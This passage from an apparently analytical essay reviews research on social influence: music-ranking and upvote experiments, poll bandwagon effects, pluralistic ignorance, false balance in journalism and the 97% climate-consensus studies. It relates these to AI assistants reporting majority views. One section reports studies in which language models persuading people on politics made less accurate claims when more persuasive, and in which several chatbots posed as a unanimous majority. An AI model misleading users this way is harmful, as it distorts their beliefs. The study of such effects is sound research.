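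Both effects were larger in the second experiment, in which the website listed the songs in order of popularity. Position probably explains part of the increase, because people tend to click on whatever is at the top, and the typical visitor listened to only one song. An assistant that lists the most common view first also combines popularity with position.

In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers secretly reversed the ranking, so the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

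Following the counts was reasonable, since a song that others download is a better bet than a random one. But each count partly reflected how earlier visitors had responded to the counts they saw, much as in an informational cascade. Visitors couldn't tell which world they were in, or that the 52metro song that was a hit in one world had flopped in another.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, found a similar effect from a single vote. On a news website where readers vote comments up or down, they gave some randomly chosen new comments one upvote or one downvote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. An artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. The 32% is a relative increase, and most people who read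 a comment don't vote.

Readers corrected an artificial downvote. The herding also varied by topic and by whether the commenter was a friend. It is therefore hard to predict from this experiment how readers would react to a majority on another question.

*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) found that comments opposing a social media post made people's attitudes somewhat more negative, though the estimate was imprecise, while supportive comments had little effect. People who saw supportive comments were more likely to name progressives as the group that comments on such posts. They had apparently noticed that commenters are not a random sample of the public. Readers have no chance to notice this when an assistant tells them only that "many people think" something.

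Taste in music has no right answer, so these experiments can't show whether influence makes people more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in closed cubicles in groups of 12 and estimated each answer five times. Between rounds, they saw all the others' estimates for some questions, only the average for others, and nothing for the rest. An estimate within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, a worse one earned less, and one more than 40% out earned nothing. Students had nothing to gain by agreeing with each other, so any influence should have been informational.

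The students' estimates converged anyway. The group's overall estimate hardly became more accurate, but the students became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues also scored how centrally the truth lay among the 12 estimates, from 0 if they all erred in the same direction to 6 if half were too low and half too high. Seeing others' estimates lowered this score by about one point.

Researchers often cite this experiment as proof that learning what others think makes people more confident without making them more accurate. That is true of the group but not of its members, because of an identity that the researchers themselves use:

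average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity of the estimates

The group's error, the diversity of the guesses and the average individual error are all measured in squared differences. Suppose the true number is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average is 90, so the group's error is 10², or 100. Each guess is 30 from the average, so the diversity is 30², or 900. The individual errors are 40² and 20², which average 1,000. If both people move to 90, the group's error is still 100, but each person's error falls to 100.

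In Zurich, the diversity of the estimates fell sharply while the group's error barely changed, so the students must have become more accurate on average. (The identity holds for the logarithms of the estimates, which the researchers used because a few students guessed enormous numbers.) Some of the students' extra confidence was therefore justified. But an outsider who later sees 12 estimates close together may reasonably mistake them for 12 separate judgements, although the truth may lie outside their range.

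The same conflict arises when an assistant tells millions of people what others think. This may help readers who know very little, but the next poll will then contain less independent information.

### Opinion polls

People most often learn how popular a view is from polls. *Back on the Bandwagon* (Marsh, 1985) uses the term "bandwagon effect" when people join the majority for any reason, and "underdog effect" for the opposite reaction.

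The most relevant experiment on policies is in Rothschild and Malhotra's *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?* (2014). They asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three proposals in a referendum. After some unrelated questions, they told each person that a certain percentage of Americans supported the proposal, and asked again. They said the percentage was an average of the best polls, but it was a random number between 20 and 80.

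Raising the stated public support from 20% to 80% raised people's own support by 8.1 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 13 points, so there is little doubt that the effect was real in this sample, but its size is uncertain. A more realistic 20-point difference in public support would change individual support by 2.7 points.

| Proposal | Effect of raising stated support from 20% to 80% | Answers close to 50 beforehand | Gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans |
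|---|---|---|---|
| More free trade agreements | 13.5 points | 20% | 4 points |
| Fewer US troops in Afghanistan | 6.3 points | 14% | 26 points |
| Public financing of elections | 3.5 points | 15% | 20 points |

Only the effect for free trade was statistically significant. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that people were more open to influence on this issue because fewer of them had made up their minds and the parties were not clearly divided over it. That is plausible, but the three estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect differed between issues.

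There is better evidence that undecided people move more. In the researchers' model, the effect is 18.8 points for someone who began at 50, and it shrinks by 0.38 points for every point away from 50. By that formula, someone who was already certain would not move. This is roughly what you would expect if people use others' opinions as information, because someone with little information of her own has more reason to rely on other people's.

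The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecies" in the title is too strong for these results. A 60-point difference in the reported figure changed support by 8.1 points, or 0.135 points per point. A faulty poll that overstated support by 10 points would therefore create about 1.4 points of real support, leaving little for a correct poll the next week to amplify. The effect would have to be one point per point for a poll's error to come fully true, and even among the undecided it was less than a third of that. Rothschild and Malhotra also did not test whether the change lasted, since they asked the second question immediately after giving the figure.

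In a similar experiment, described on a London School of Economics blog, people who saw a poll about an issue had much the same opinions on it as people who didn't. On vaccination, however, people who saw the poll and revised their estimate of what others thought also tended to shift their own attitude towards the majority. This is only a correlation, and people who are easily persuaded may revise both their estimate and their attitude.

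Results for candidates and parties conflict more. Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues, in *How do opinion polls affect voters*, found a bandwagon effect among Danes, which was stronger when a party was gaining support than when it was losing it. Barnfield, in *The Bandwagon Effect*, found that British voters in 2017 who saw polls showing Labour's share growing became more likely to vote Labour. But Americans who saw polls showing Joe Biden ahead in their state in 2020 became less likely to vote for him.

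In his 2020 review of the field, Matthew Barnfield attributes some of this confusion to researchers using one name for different things. A party can be in the lead, or it can be gaining support while still in third place. Biden's lead was the first kind of news, and Labour's growth in 2017 was the second. In six British experiments with more than 14,000 participants, rising polls made people expect a party to do better (Barnfield, 2023). Expecting a party to win doesn't mean wanting to vote for it, let alone thinking its policies are right.

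Evidence from real elections is also mixed. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) describes two natural experiments with opposite results. During Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical faults delayed some voters until after the first results were out, and those voters shifted towards the leader. In India, states banned the publication of polls at different times, and trailing parties did better where polls were available.

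The two effects can also cancel out. If 5% of voters switch to the leading party because it leads and another 5% leave it for the same reason, the total doesn't change, although the poll has changed one vote in ten. *Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects* (2025) makes this point and adds, from surveys of 1,001 people, that people underestimate a poll's effect on themselves when it has weakened their existing attitude. So if an AI reports how common a view is, asking users whether this influenced them would be a poor test of its effect.

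To find out why voters switch, Lammers and colleagues asked 1,007 Poles about their voting intentions a month before the 2019 election and about their actual votes afterwards. They also measured seven possible reasons for switching, including knowledge of politics, a need to belong and a concern for fairness. Voters who switched to a leading party tended to score low on a quiz about Polish politics, while those who switched to a trailing party tended to believe in equality. The researchers confirmed both patterns in two simulated elections in which they varied expertise and fairness.

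They conclude that bandwagon voters are mostly following a rule of thumb that the majority is usually right, rather than trying to join the winners. Rothschild, in a post reprinted by Mike Norman Economics (2012), reports finding both motives and sees the informational one as a reason for optimism about democracy. Relying on others for information is sensible when they are informed, but the people most likely to use the rule are the least able to check whether it applies.

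*Bandwagon Effect*, an encyclopedia entry by Schmitt-Beck (2016), concludes that bandwagon effects exist but are usually weak and depend on specific conditions. Later evidence gives little reason to change that conclusion. A single accurate poll figure will probably move undecided people a little and not change most people's opinions. An assistant that gives such figures to hundreds of millions of people could still change many opinions.

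### When people are wrong about each other

Readers who aren't given a prevalence figure still have their own guesses about what others think, and these vary widely. In a follow-up to Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment, people's guesses about public support for a policy had a standard deviation of 19 points. Guesses are also often wrong in the same direction. When most members of a group are mistaken about what the group thinks, this is called pluralistic ignorance.

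In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller described a well-known case at Princeton University. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which recreates human experiments with AI agents, summarises three of their surveys, with 468 students in all. Students rated how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, they rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student, which can't be true of everyone. In a survey about the university's ban on beer kegs, students who thought their view was unusual were less willing to act on it and felt more alienated from the university.

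*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes pluralistic ignorance as persistent but fragile. It persists because people hide their doubts, so each person sees only the others' apparent approval. But a credible count of people's private views can expose the mistake.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested such a correction in Saudi Arabia, where a husband usually had the final say on whether his wife took a job. They brought 500 young married men in Riyadh together in groups of about 30. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but nearly three-quarters underestimated how many of the others in the room agreed.

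The researchers then told half the men the true figure for their group. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that helps women find jobs. The service was chosen by 32% of the men who had heard the figure and 23% of those who had not. A few months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. The difference in how many had such a job was small and not statistically significant.

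Most of the men already thought that women should be allowed to work and didn't need the majority to convince them, so it would be misleading to call this a bandwagon effect. They had held back because they thought other men would disapprove. They could learn from the figure that they were wrong, because a headcount is direct evidence of what other men think.

Leonardo Bursztyn and David Yang (2022) reviewed dozens of field studies and found that people misjudge what others think about many subjects. People tend to err in the same direction, and they are more wrong about groups they don't belong to. Their guesses also lean towards their own opinions. Giving people the right figure usually corrects their beliefs about others and sometimes changes what they do.

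In the largest example, Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about climate change. Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people thought only 43% of others in their country would. Someone who will contribute only if others do has a practical reason to want to know how many would.

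The share who would actually pay is presumably below 69%, because saying yes to a pollster doesn't commit anyone to paying. People who guessed 43% may have been estimating how many of their neighbours would pay, rather than how many would say they would. An assistant that corrects such a guess should therefore report that 69% *said* they were willing to pay.

Correct figures also don't reliably improve behaviour. Universities have long told students how little their classmates drink, hoping to get them to drink less. Foxcroft and colleagues reviewed about 70 trials for Cochrane in 2015 and concluded that the effects were too small to matter in practice. In a 2007 study in California, Wesley Schultz and colleagues told households how much electricity their neighbours used on average. Heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more because they treated the average as a standard to meet.

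### When an AI supplies the majority

Several large experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how AI systems change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what happens when people learn what the majority thinks. Across three studies with 76,977 participants, 19 language models argued with British adults about political issues. Each model followed a randomly chosen strategy, and one strategy was to show that other people agreed.

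The most effective strategy was to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. No other strategy, including appealing to what others think, beat that basic instruction by more than 1.4 points. Participants seem to have been more impressed by apparent evidence than by how many people held a view. That is encouraging, but the models' claims also became less accurate in the conditions that made them more persuasive. The comparison is also imperfect because a model appealing to what others think could use ordinary arguments as well.

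Effects on opinions are also a poor guide to effects on actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. Supplying information about the issue raised signing by 16 percentage points, the smallest effect of the eight strategies tested. None of the eight relied mainly on what others think. The Saudi experiment suggests that information about others' views could work differently, since it changed what men did without needing to change their opinion.

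Short AI answers can shift attitudes too. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. People's attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, as large an effect as Rothschild and Malhotra found when they raised the reported level of public support from 20% to 80%. The summaries described consequences, not how many people held each view, so the study doesn't show how users would respond to a percentage.

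In other experiments, the AI systems are the majority. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 127 people discussed one question of fact and one of values with three chatbots. In one condition, all three chatbots disagreed with them throughout. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that people changed their attitudes more after watching an AI agent be persuaded by an argument than after watching it resist. A user who counts three chatbots running on the same model as three independent opinions gives their agreement far too much weight.

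There does not seem to be a published experiment in which an assistant answers a factual question and a random subset of users also learns how many people hold each view. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run, but it would need more people than many of the experiments described here. If the effect were 2.7 points, as Rothschild and Malhotra's results imply for a 20-point difference in public support, and opinions varied as much as in their study, the experiment would need roughly 4,500 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It should also ask users how strong they think the evidence is, because a user can learn that a view is common without concluding that it is well supported.

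## False balance in journalism

A news report can mislead people without containing a false statement, by how it divides its space between opposing views. In the summer of 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate the question "Is climate change real?" with Philip Foster, who denies that it is. Read refused and explained why in *The Guardian*. The station replaced him with a virologist and held the debate. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) uses this broadcast to explain how a rule meant to make reporting fair can give listeners a false belief.

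The rule of balance is that reporters should give roughly equal attention to legitimate spokespeople for each side of a significant dispute. British and American newsrooms adopted it in the first half of the twentieth century, mainly for politics. It also saves work, because a reporter with a deadline and no scientific training can easily quote a climatologist and his critic but can't check which of them is right.

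A listener who hears the BBC debate whether climate change is real is likely to reason that the BBC doesn't usually debate settled questions, so the answer must still be in doubt. This inference is sensible for someone who knows little else about the subject. But if a station debates everything, its debates are no evidence that a question is open, and its listeners don't know this. Terzian argues that broadcasters deserve most of the blame because they can predict the inference. A chatbot that gives each side one paragraph invites the same inference.

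Giving two views equal space can mislead people about the evidence, about how expert opinion is distributed, or about both. On climate change it does both, but the two errors can also be in opposite directions, or one can occur without the other. In 1988, after Marshall's trial of antibiotics for ulcers, an article that gave equal space to acid and infection would have overstated how many specialists accepted infection and understated the evidence for it. An article can also correctly report that 97% of climate scientists agree and then spend half its length on the arguments of the other 3%. Its readers would know how the experts are divided, but might think the minority had an equally good case.

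### Counting balanced articles

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) is the best-known study of false balance in journalism. It sampled 636 of 3,543 news stories on global warming that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* published from 1988 to 2002. Of the 340 sampled stories that raised the question of whether humans contribute to global warming, the study classified 53% as balanced, meaning that they gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming.

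In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution to global warming. Balanced stories became the norm in 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. Opponents of climate policy understood that this norm helped them. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a draft industry plan, leaked in 1998, to recruit sympathetic scientists and train them in public relations. The plan's measures of success included the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

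The 53% figure probably overstates the problem in the early years. Boykoff and Boykoff took their standard mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. But in its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said that the warming observed so far could be largely natural and that scientists might need a decade or more to be sure. A reporter who gave natural and human causes equal attention in 1991 was not far from the IPCC's position on that point, though the same coverage would have been a long way from it by 2002.

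The researchers also found that 78% of stories about what to do gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones, and they counted this as bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that this confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection is sound, since whether to make cuts mandatory is partly a question of values.

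Maxwell Boykoff later helped run a much larger follow-up, *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021). It covered 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The causes of climate change came up in 2,662 of them.

| How the article treated the human contribution | Four US papers, 1988–2002 | Three US papers, 2005–2019 | All 17 papers, 2005–2019 |
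|---|---|---|---|
| Presented or emphasised it | 41% | 92% | 90% |
| Gave both views roughly equal attention | 53% | 6% | 6% |
| Doubted it or played it down | 6% | 2% | 4% |

The comparison isn't exact, because the later sample includes letters and editorials, and only the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* are in both samples. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 53% to 6%. McAllister and colleagues note that other researchers often cite the 2004 study as if it described current coverage, and they ask for an end to such blanket statements.

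A few conservative papers had the highest rates of inaccurate articles, most of which were not examples of false balance. In Canada's *National Post*, 9% of the articles were balanced and 20% denied or played down the human role. The figures for Britain's *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday* were almost the same.

Newspapers covered the supposed link between vaccines and autism in a similar way. The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013) cites a study by Christopher Clarke, who classed 60% of British articles and 49% of American ones from 1998 to 2006 as balanced. However, Clarke's category included articles that mentioned neither view, so the share that presented both may have been much smaller.

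In September 2025, the US president warned that taking paracetamol during pregnancy might cause autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a recent medical review, argues that reporters again created false balance by presenting his warning and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

### What balance does to readers

Dixon and Clarke's *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles: one with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one with only the claims for it, one with only the claims against it, and one about something else. People who read the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. Their similar experiment with 320 students, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), found that readers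 of the two-sided article were also less likely to plan to vaccinate their future children.

These readers had little other information. If an article quotes one expert on each side and doesn't mention that nearly all the others agree with one of them, readers can reasonably conclude that experts disagree. An obvious remedy is to report how many experts hold each view.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether that is enough. In three experiments, about 800 Americans saw tables showing how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review. They then estimated each film's overall score out of 100 on a review website. Critics had praised five of the films and were lukewarm or divided about the rest. Some participants also read an excerpt from each film's most positive review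 and one from its most negative, labelled as such.

People who read the excerpts separated the good films from the mediocre ones less sharply, even though the excerpts added almost no information to the table. The effect was small. In the first experiment, the average estimate for a good film was 88 with the excerpts and 90 without. In the third, Koehler asked people to rate each excerpt to make sure they read it, and the averages were 84 with the excerpts and 89 without.

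Koehler's last experiment is closer to journalism. Each of the 402 participants read one statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists largely agreed with two of the four statements: 93% thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 86% thought that letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers. No more than 40% agreed with either of the other two, which were about automation and the minimum wage. Some participants also read a short comment from an economist who agreed and another from one who disagreed, and knew that Koehler had deliberately picked one from each side.

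The comments made people see less agreement on the two statements that nearly all the economists accepted, and made little difference on the others. They also made people less likely to say that economists agreed enough on those two issues to guide government policy. It didn't matter whether the percentages came before or after the comments, but people were more willing to base policy on expert opinion if the economist who agreed commented first.

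Koehler measured perceived agreement with several questions. The comments clearly reduced it when he asked how much agreement there was. The effect was weaker, and not statistically significant, when he asked how many of 20 similar economists would agree with the statement. People could get that answer almost directly from the table, since 93% of 20 is about 19. The difference between the questions could be chance, but it suggests that people remembered the number and took it to mean less agreement than they would have without the comments.

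Giving readers the correct number therefore does not fully remove the distortion, even when they know how the quotations were chosen. Koehler suggests that people may not sufficiently discount a comment they know was picked because it dissents, that two opposing comments may make them think of opinion as evenly split, or that conflict may make them less sure. His participants probably had few strong opinions about taxi fares, so readers may react differently on climate change or vaccines. The effect could also be larger in an ordinary news story, where the quotations are prominent and the number, if included, appears much later.

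### Weight-of-evidence reporting

Koehler tested the most precise form of weight-of-evidence reporting, a remedy that the journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody described in 2005. Reporters still quote more than one view, but they also find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell the audience. They don't have to decide for themselves who is right.

Dunwoody treats evidence and expert opinion together, which works as long as they agree. They disagreed about ulcers in 1988, so a reporter's summary would have depended on whether she called specialists or read Marshall's trial. Skeptical Science's *Reasons to avoid false balance and fake debates* names the two separately, as weight of evidence and weight of experts, which makes it easier to notice when a report gives only one.

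Several trials suggest that the remedy helps. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, asked 714 Americans what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming:

| What people read first | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| No article or message | 69% |
| A balanced article | 64% |
| An explanation of false balance, then the balanced article | 70% |
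| The 97% figure, then the balanced article | 86% |
| Both messages, then the balanced article | 84% |

The balanced article lowered estimates by about five points and had no statistically significant effect on whether people accepted climate change. Learning the 97% figure first did far more than offset that drop. This is consistent with Koehler's finding, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Cook and colleagues compared people who had the number with people who didn't, while Koehler gave everyone the number and found that opposing comments still reduced its effect. Cook and colleagues had no group that saw only the 97% figure, so their experiment can't show how much higher than 86% the estimate would have been without the article.

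A statement about the weight of the evidence can also work when people read it after a contrarian view. In three experiments on climate change by Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2021), contrarian views lowered people's estimates of how much experts agreed, whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. People who then read such a statement showed no drop, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose.

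Giving each side space in proportion to its support seems to work less well. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly students, a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. The panel had either three advocates of the vaccine and three opponents, or five advocates and one opponent. The discussion made viewers less willing to have the vaccine, and the researchers found no evidence that the five-to-one panel reduced this effect, even when all the guests spoke. All the advocates worked for the same agency, so viewers may have been right not to treat their opinions as independent.

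A short warning before the discussion, explaining false balance in general terms, did help. In the last experiment, it protected viewers' confidence in the vaccine and their intention to have it, though the effects were small. It therefore seems more promising to state the weight of the evidence, or to explain how a debate can mislead, than to expect an audience to infer that weight from who gets the most time.

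### The BBC's change of practice

In 2011 the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, published a review of its science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. He praised the coverage in general but thought the BBC applied its impartiality rules too rigidly and gave undue attention to marginal opinions. The BBC began holding workshops for its staff, and in 2014 the Trust told journalists to try to establish where the weight of scientific agreement lies and make it clear to audiences.

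Practice changed more slowly. In August 2017 Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer, wrongly said on Radio 4 that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous ten years, and the presenter didn't challenge him. The regulator, Ofcom, ruled that the BBC had broken its rules on accuracy. The Cambridgeshire debate took place a few months after the ruling.

In September 2018 the BBC's director of news, Fran Unsworth, sent staff a briefing on climate change. In it, the BBC admitted that it got the subject wrong too often and told journalists that they didn't need a climate change denier for balance, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny the score of a football match. It also said there was room for debate about how fast the climate will change and what governments should do. Boykoff and Boykoff had failed to distinguish findings from policy in this way.

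British broadcasters work to a standard of "due impartiality", which under Ofcom's code does not require dividing time equally between views. The BBC's guidelines, which Terzian quotes, refer to giving "due weight" to the main strands of argument, and Wikipedia's editors have a similarly named rule. The American broadcaster NPR is more explicit in its ethics handbook, which says its reports should acknowledge when the evidence on a controversy weighs heavily on one side.

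The phrase "due weight" doesn't specify what determines how much weight a view should get. In 2022 David Jordan, the BBC's director of editorial policy, said that people who believe the Earth is flat should also expect the BBC to represent their views appropriately. He thought they should get very little airtime, but that the BBC would have to address the subject more if many people came to believe it. Their numbers would be a good reason to report on the belief, and perhaps to explain why it is wrong, but not to treat the shape of the Earth as more doubtful. An audience that hears more flat-earthers on the radio may not realize that the extra airtime reflects how common the belief is rather than how strong the evidence for it is.

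### Who judges the evidence

Calling a report falsely balanced implies that one side has much better evidence, and someone has to make that judgement. If they get it wrong, the accusation can shut out a view that deserved a hearing. In *Climate journalism is broken*, Pielke argues that the idea of "balance as bias" has been so successful that climate reporting now typically includes only voices that suit a preferred narrative.

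Early coverage of the origin of COVID-19 is a good test. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. That month, after Senator Tom Cotton suggested that the virus might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan, the *Washington Post* reported that he was repeating a conspiracy theory that experts had already debunked. Other outlets reported similarly, and in early 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said the virus was man-made.

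Nobody had debunked the idea of a laboratory accident. Scientists had compared the virus's genome with those of related viruses and found reasons to doubt that anyone had engineered it. But a natural virus that escaped from a laboratory would look natural too, so this evidence did little to rule out an accident. The *Lancet* statement was also weaker evidence of expert agreement than it appeared. One of its organisers, Peter Daszak, ran a charity that had funded research on bat viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the statement declared no competing interests.

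In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both explanations remained viable. Within weeks, Facebook dropped its ban and the *Post* removed the word "debunked" from its article. The question is still open, though the published evidence favours an animal source. Two studies in 2022 strengthened the case that the outbreak began at a market in Wuhan. In a survey published in 2024, 168 experts on average put the probability of a natural origin at 77% and of a research accident at 21%. In 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization also favoured an animal source, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not provided. About two-thirds of Americans told pollsters in 2023 that the virus had probably come from a laboratory.

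The objection is therefore right about this case. In February 2020, equal space for both explanations would have misled readers less than the word "debunked" did. But a rule has to work for other cases too. In the same months, some people claimed that 5G phone masts were causing the disease, and a newspaper that gave every claim equal space would have had to give it to that one. In practice no newspaper gives every claim equal space, because the balance rule applies only to legitimate spokespeople and significant disputes. Editorial staff have to decide who is legitimate, and readers seldom learn how they decide.

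Weight-of-evidence reporting also requires reporters to say how much evidence there is on each claim, not only which side is stronger. In 2020, a reporter following this approach could have written that most virologists who had commented favoured a natural origin for the virus that causes COVID-19, that its genome counted against deliberate engineering, and that there was very little evidence either way about a laboratory accident. That report would have been accurate and would not have needed a correction in 2021.

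It is harder to say how a reporter who can't read a genome should arrive at such a summary. *Should science journalists know science?* (2025) proposes that science journalists rely on confirming what they are told, and rejects the common answer that they need scientific knowledge of their own. In this case, a reporter could have asked who organised the *Lancet* statement, then called virologists who had not signed it and had no connection with Wuhan.

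## Telling people that experts agree

Weight-of-evidence reporting describes where most experts stand as one part of a longer story. A consensus message gives only the share of experts who agree, to inform people or change what they believe. By far the most studied example is "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening".

### Where the 97% comes from

*Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) made the figure famous. Volunteers at Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against human-caused climate change, searched a database for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". Two volunteers rated each of 11,944 abstracts, or summaries, without seeing the paper's authors or journal.

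Of these abstracts, 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% called the cause uncertain. The other 66.4% took no position. The team excluded those when calculating the level of agreement, and 97.1% of the remaining abstracts endorsed human-caused warming.

Leaving out two-thirds of the abstracts is less of a problem than it sounds, because a paper on how warming affects barley, for example, doesn't need to say what causes the warming. The team also emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own full papers, and 1,200 did. They rated 35.5% of their papers as taking no position and 97.2% of the rest as endorsing human-caused warming.

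The ratings themselves are easier to criticise. The volunteers accepted human-caused warming, which the paper lists as a possible source of bias, and the two raters initially disagreed on a third of the abstracts. Tol (2016), in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, objects that the team did not test whether some raters were consistently more generous than others, or explain how it kept the raters independent. He adds that clearing up such points would make the study the best estimate of the consensus. The authors' ratings of their own papers partly answer the worry about bias, although only 14% of the authors replied, and those who liked the project may have been more likely to reply.

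Another problem is that the paper describes the consensus as the view that humans are very likely causing most of the current warming, but it counted abstracts as endorsing that view if they said or merely implied that humans contribute, even if they didn't say how much. Only 64 abstracts explicitly attributed more than half of the warming to humans, and nine explicitly attributed less than half. Some critics have used the figure of 64 to argue that the true consensus is below 1%, but this counts every paper that gives no percentage as disagreeing. The study is good evidence that very few papers reject human-caused warming, but weaker evidence about how many scientists think humans cause most of it.

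To find out how many scientists agree, it is better to ask them. In a 2021 study, Krista Myers and colleagues surveyed some 2,500 earth scientists, and about 91% said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. Among the 153 whose publications confirmed that they were climate experts, the share was nearly 99%.

Newer counts of papers are also above 97%. Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry (2021) drew a random sample of 3,000 from the 88,125 climate papers published since 2012, found four that were sceptical, and put agreement above 99%. Their highest figure, 99.85%, counts papers without a position as agreeing. Leaving those papers out, as the 2013 team did, gives 99.5%.

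### From perceived agreement to support for policy

Most people put the figure much lower than 97%, and the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues think this matters for policy. Their gateway belief model describes how a consensus message could change opinions in three steps:

1. A person reads that 97% of climate scientists agree, and raises her estimate of how many do.
2. She takes agreement among experts as a sign that they are right. She becomes surer that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and she worries about it more.
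3. Being surer and more worried, she wants more done about it.

Perceived agreement is the "gateway" to the other beliefs. The model predicts that the effect will shrink at each step, because the message covers only what scientists think, not what anyone should do.

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden et al., 2015) tested this on 1,104 Americans. Ten groups were shown, in formats such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. An eleventh group read unrelated news. Participants estimated the level of scientific agreement before and after, and their estimates rose by 12.8 percentage points more in the groups that saw the message than in the group that read the news.

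A statistical model then estimated the later steps on scales from 0 to 100. For example, each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.15 points more belief that humans are responsible, and each extra point of worry went with 0.19 points more support for action. Even if the model is correct, multiplying the published figures along every route from the message to support gives a total rise in support of about half a point, which is much smaller than the initial change.

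The legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalysed the data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017) and concluded that the experiment had not shown even this much. He points out that most of the published before-and-after averages mixed people who had seen the message with people who had not. When he separated the groups, support for action had risen 2.1 points more, and belief in climate change 2.5 points more, among those who saw the message. Neither difference was statistically significant.

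Kahan also objected that only the first step of the model used the random assignment. The later steps were correlations across all the participants, including those who had read about a Star Wars cartoon, so they would look much the same if some people just gave higher answers to everything the second time.

He also had doubts about the questions. People were told to assume that climate change is happening when they answered the one about human causes, so their answers could not show whether any of the 20% to 25% of Americans who denied the warming had changed their minds. The question about support was whether "people should be doing more or less", without mention of any policy or cost.

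Kahan was right that the experiment did not establish its conclusion, but the results did not refute that conclusion either. The control group had only about a hundred people, and his own figures are compatible with anything from a slight fall in support to a rise of nearly five points.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, repeated the test with 6,301 Americans in two equal groups. This time the message group gained more than the control group on every question, and chance is very unlikely to explain the differences. Estimates of agreement rose by about 16 points more. On seven-point scales, belief that humans cause the warming rose by 0.20 points more, and support for action by 0.08. Kahan had already complained that a large enough sample makes even a trivial effect statistically significant. The larger experiment does show that the message increased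 support in this sample, but only very slightly.

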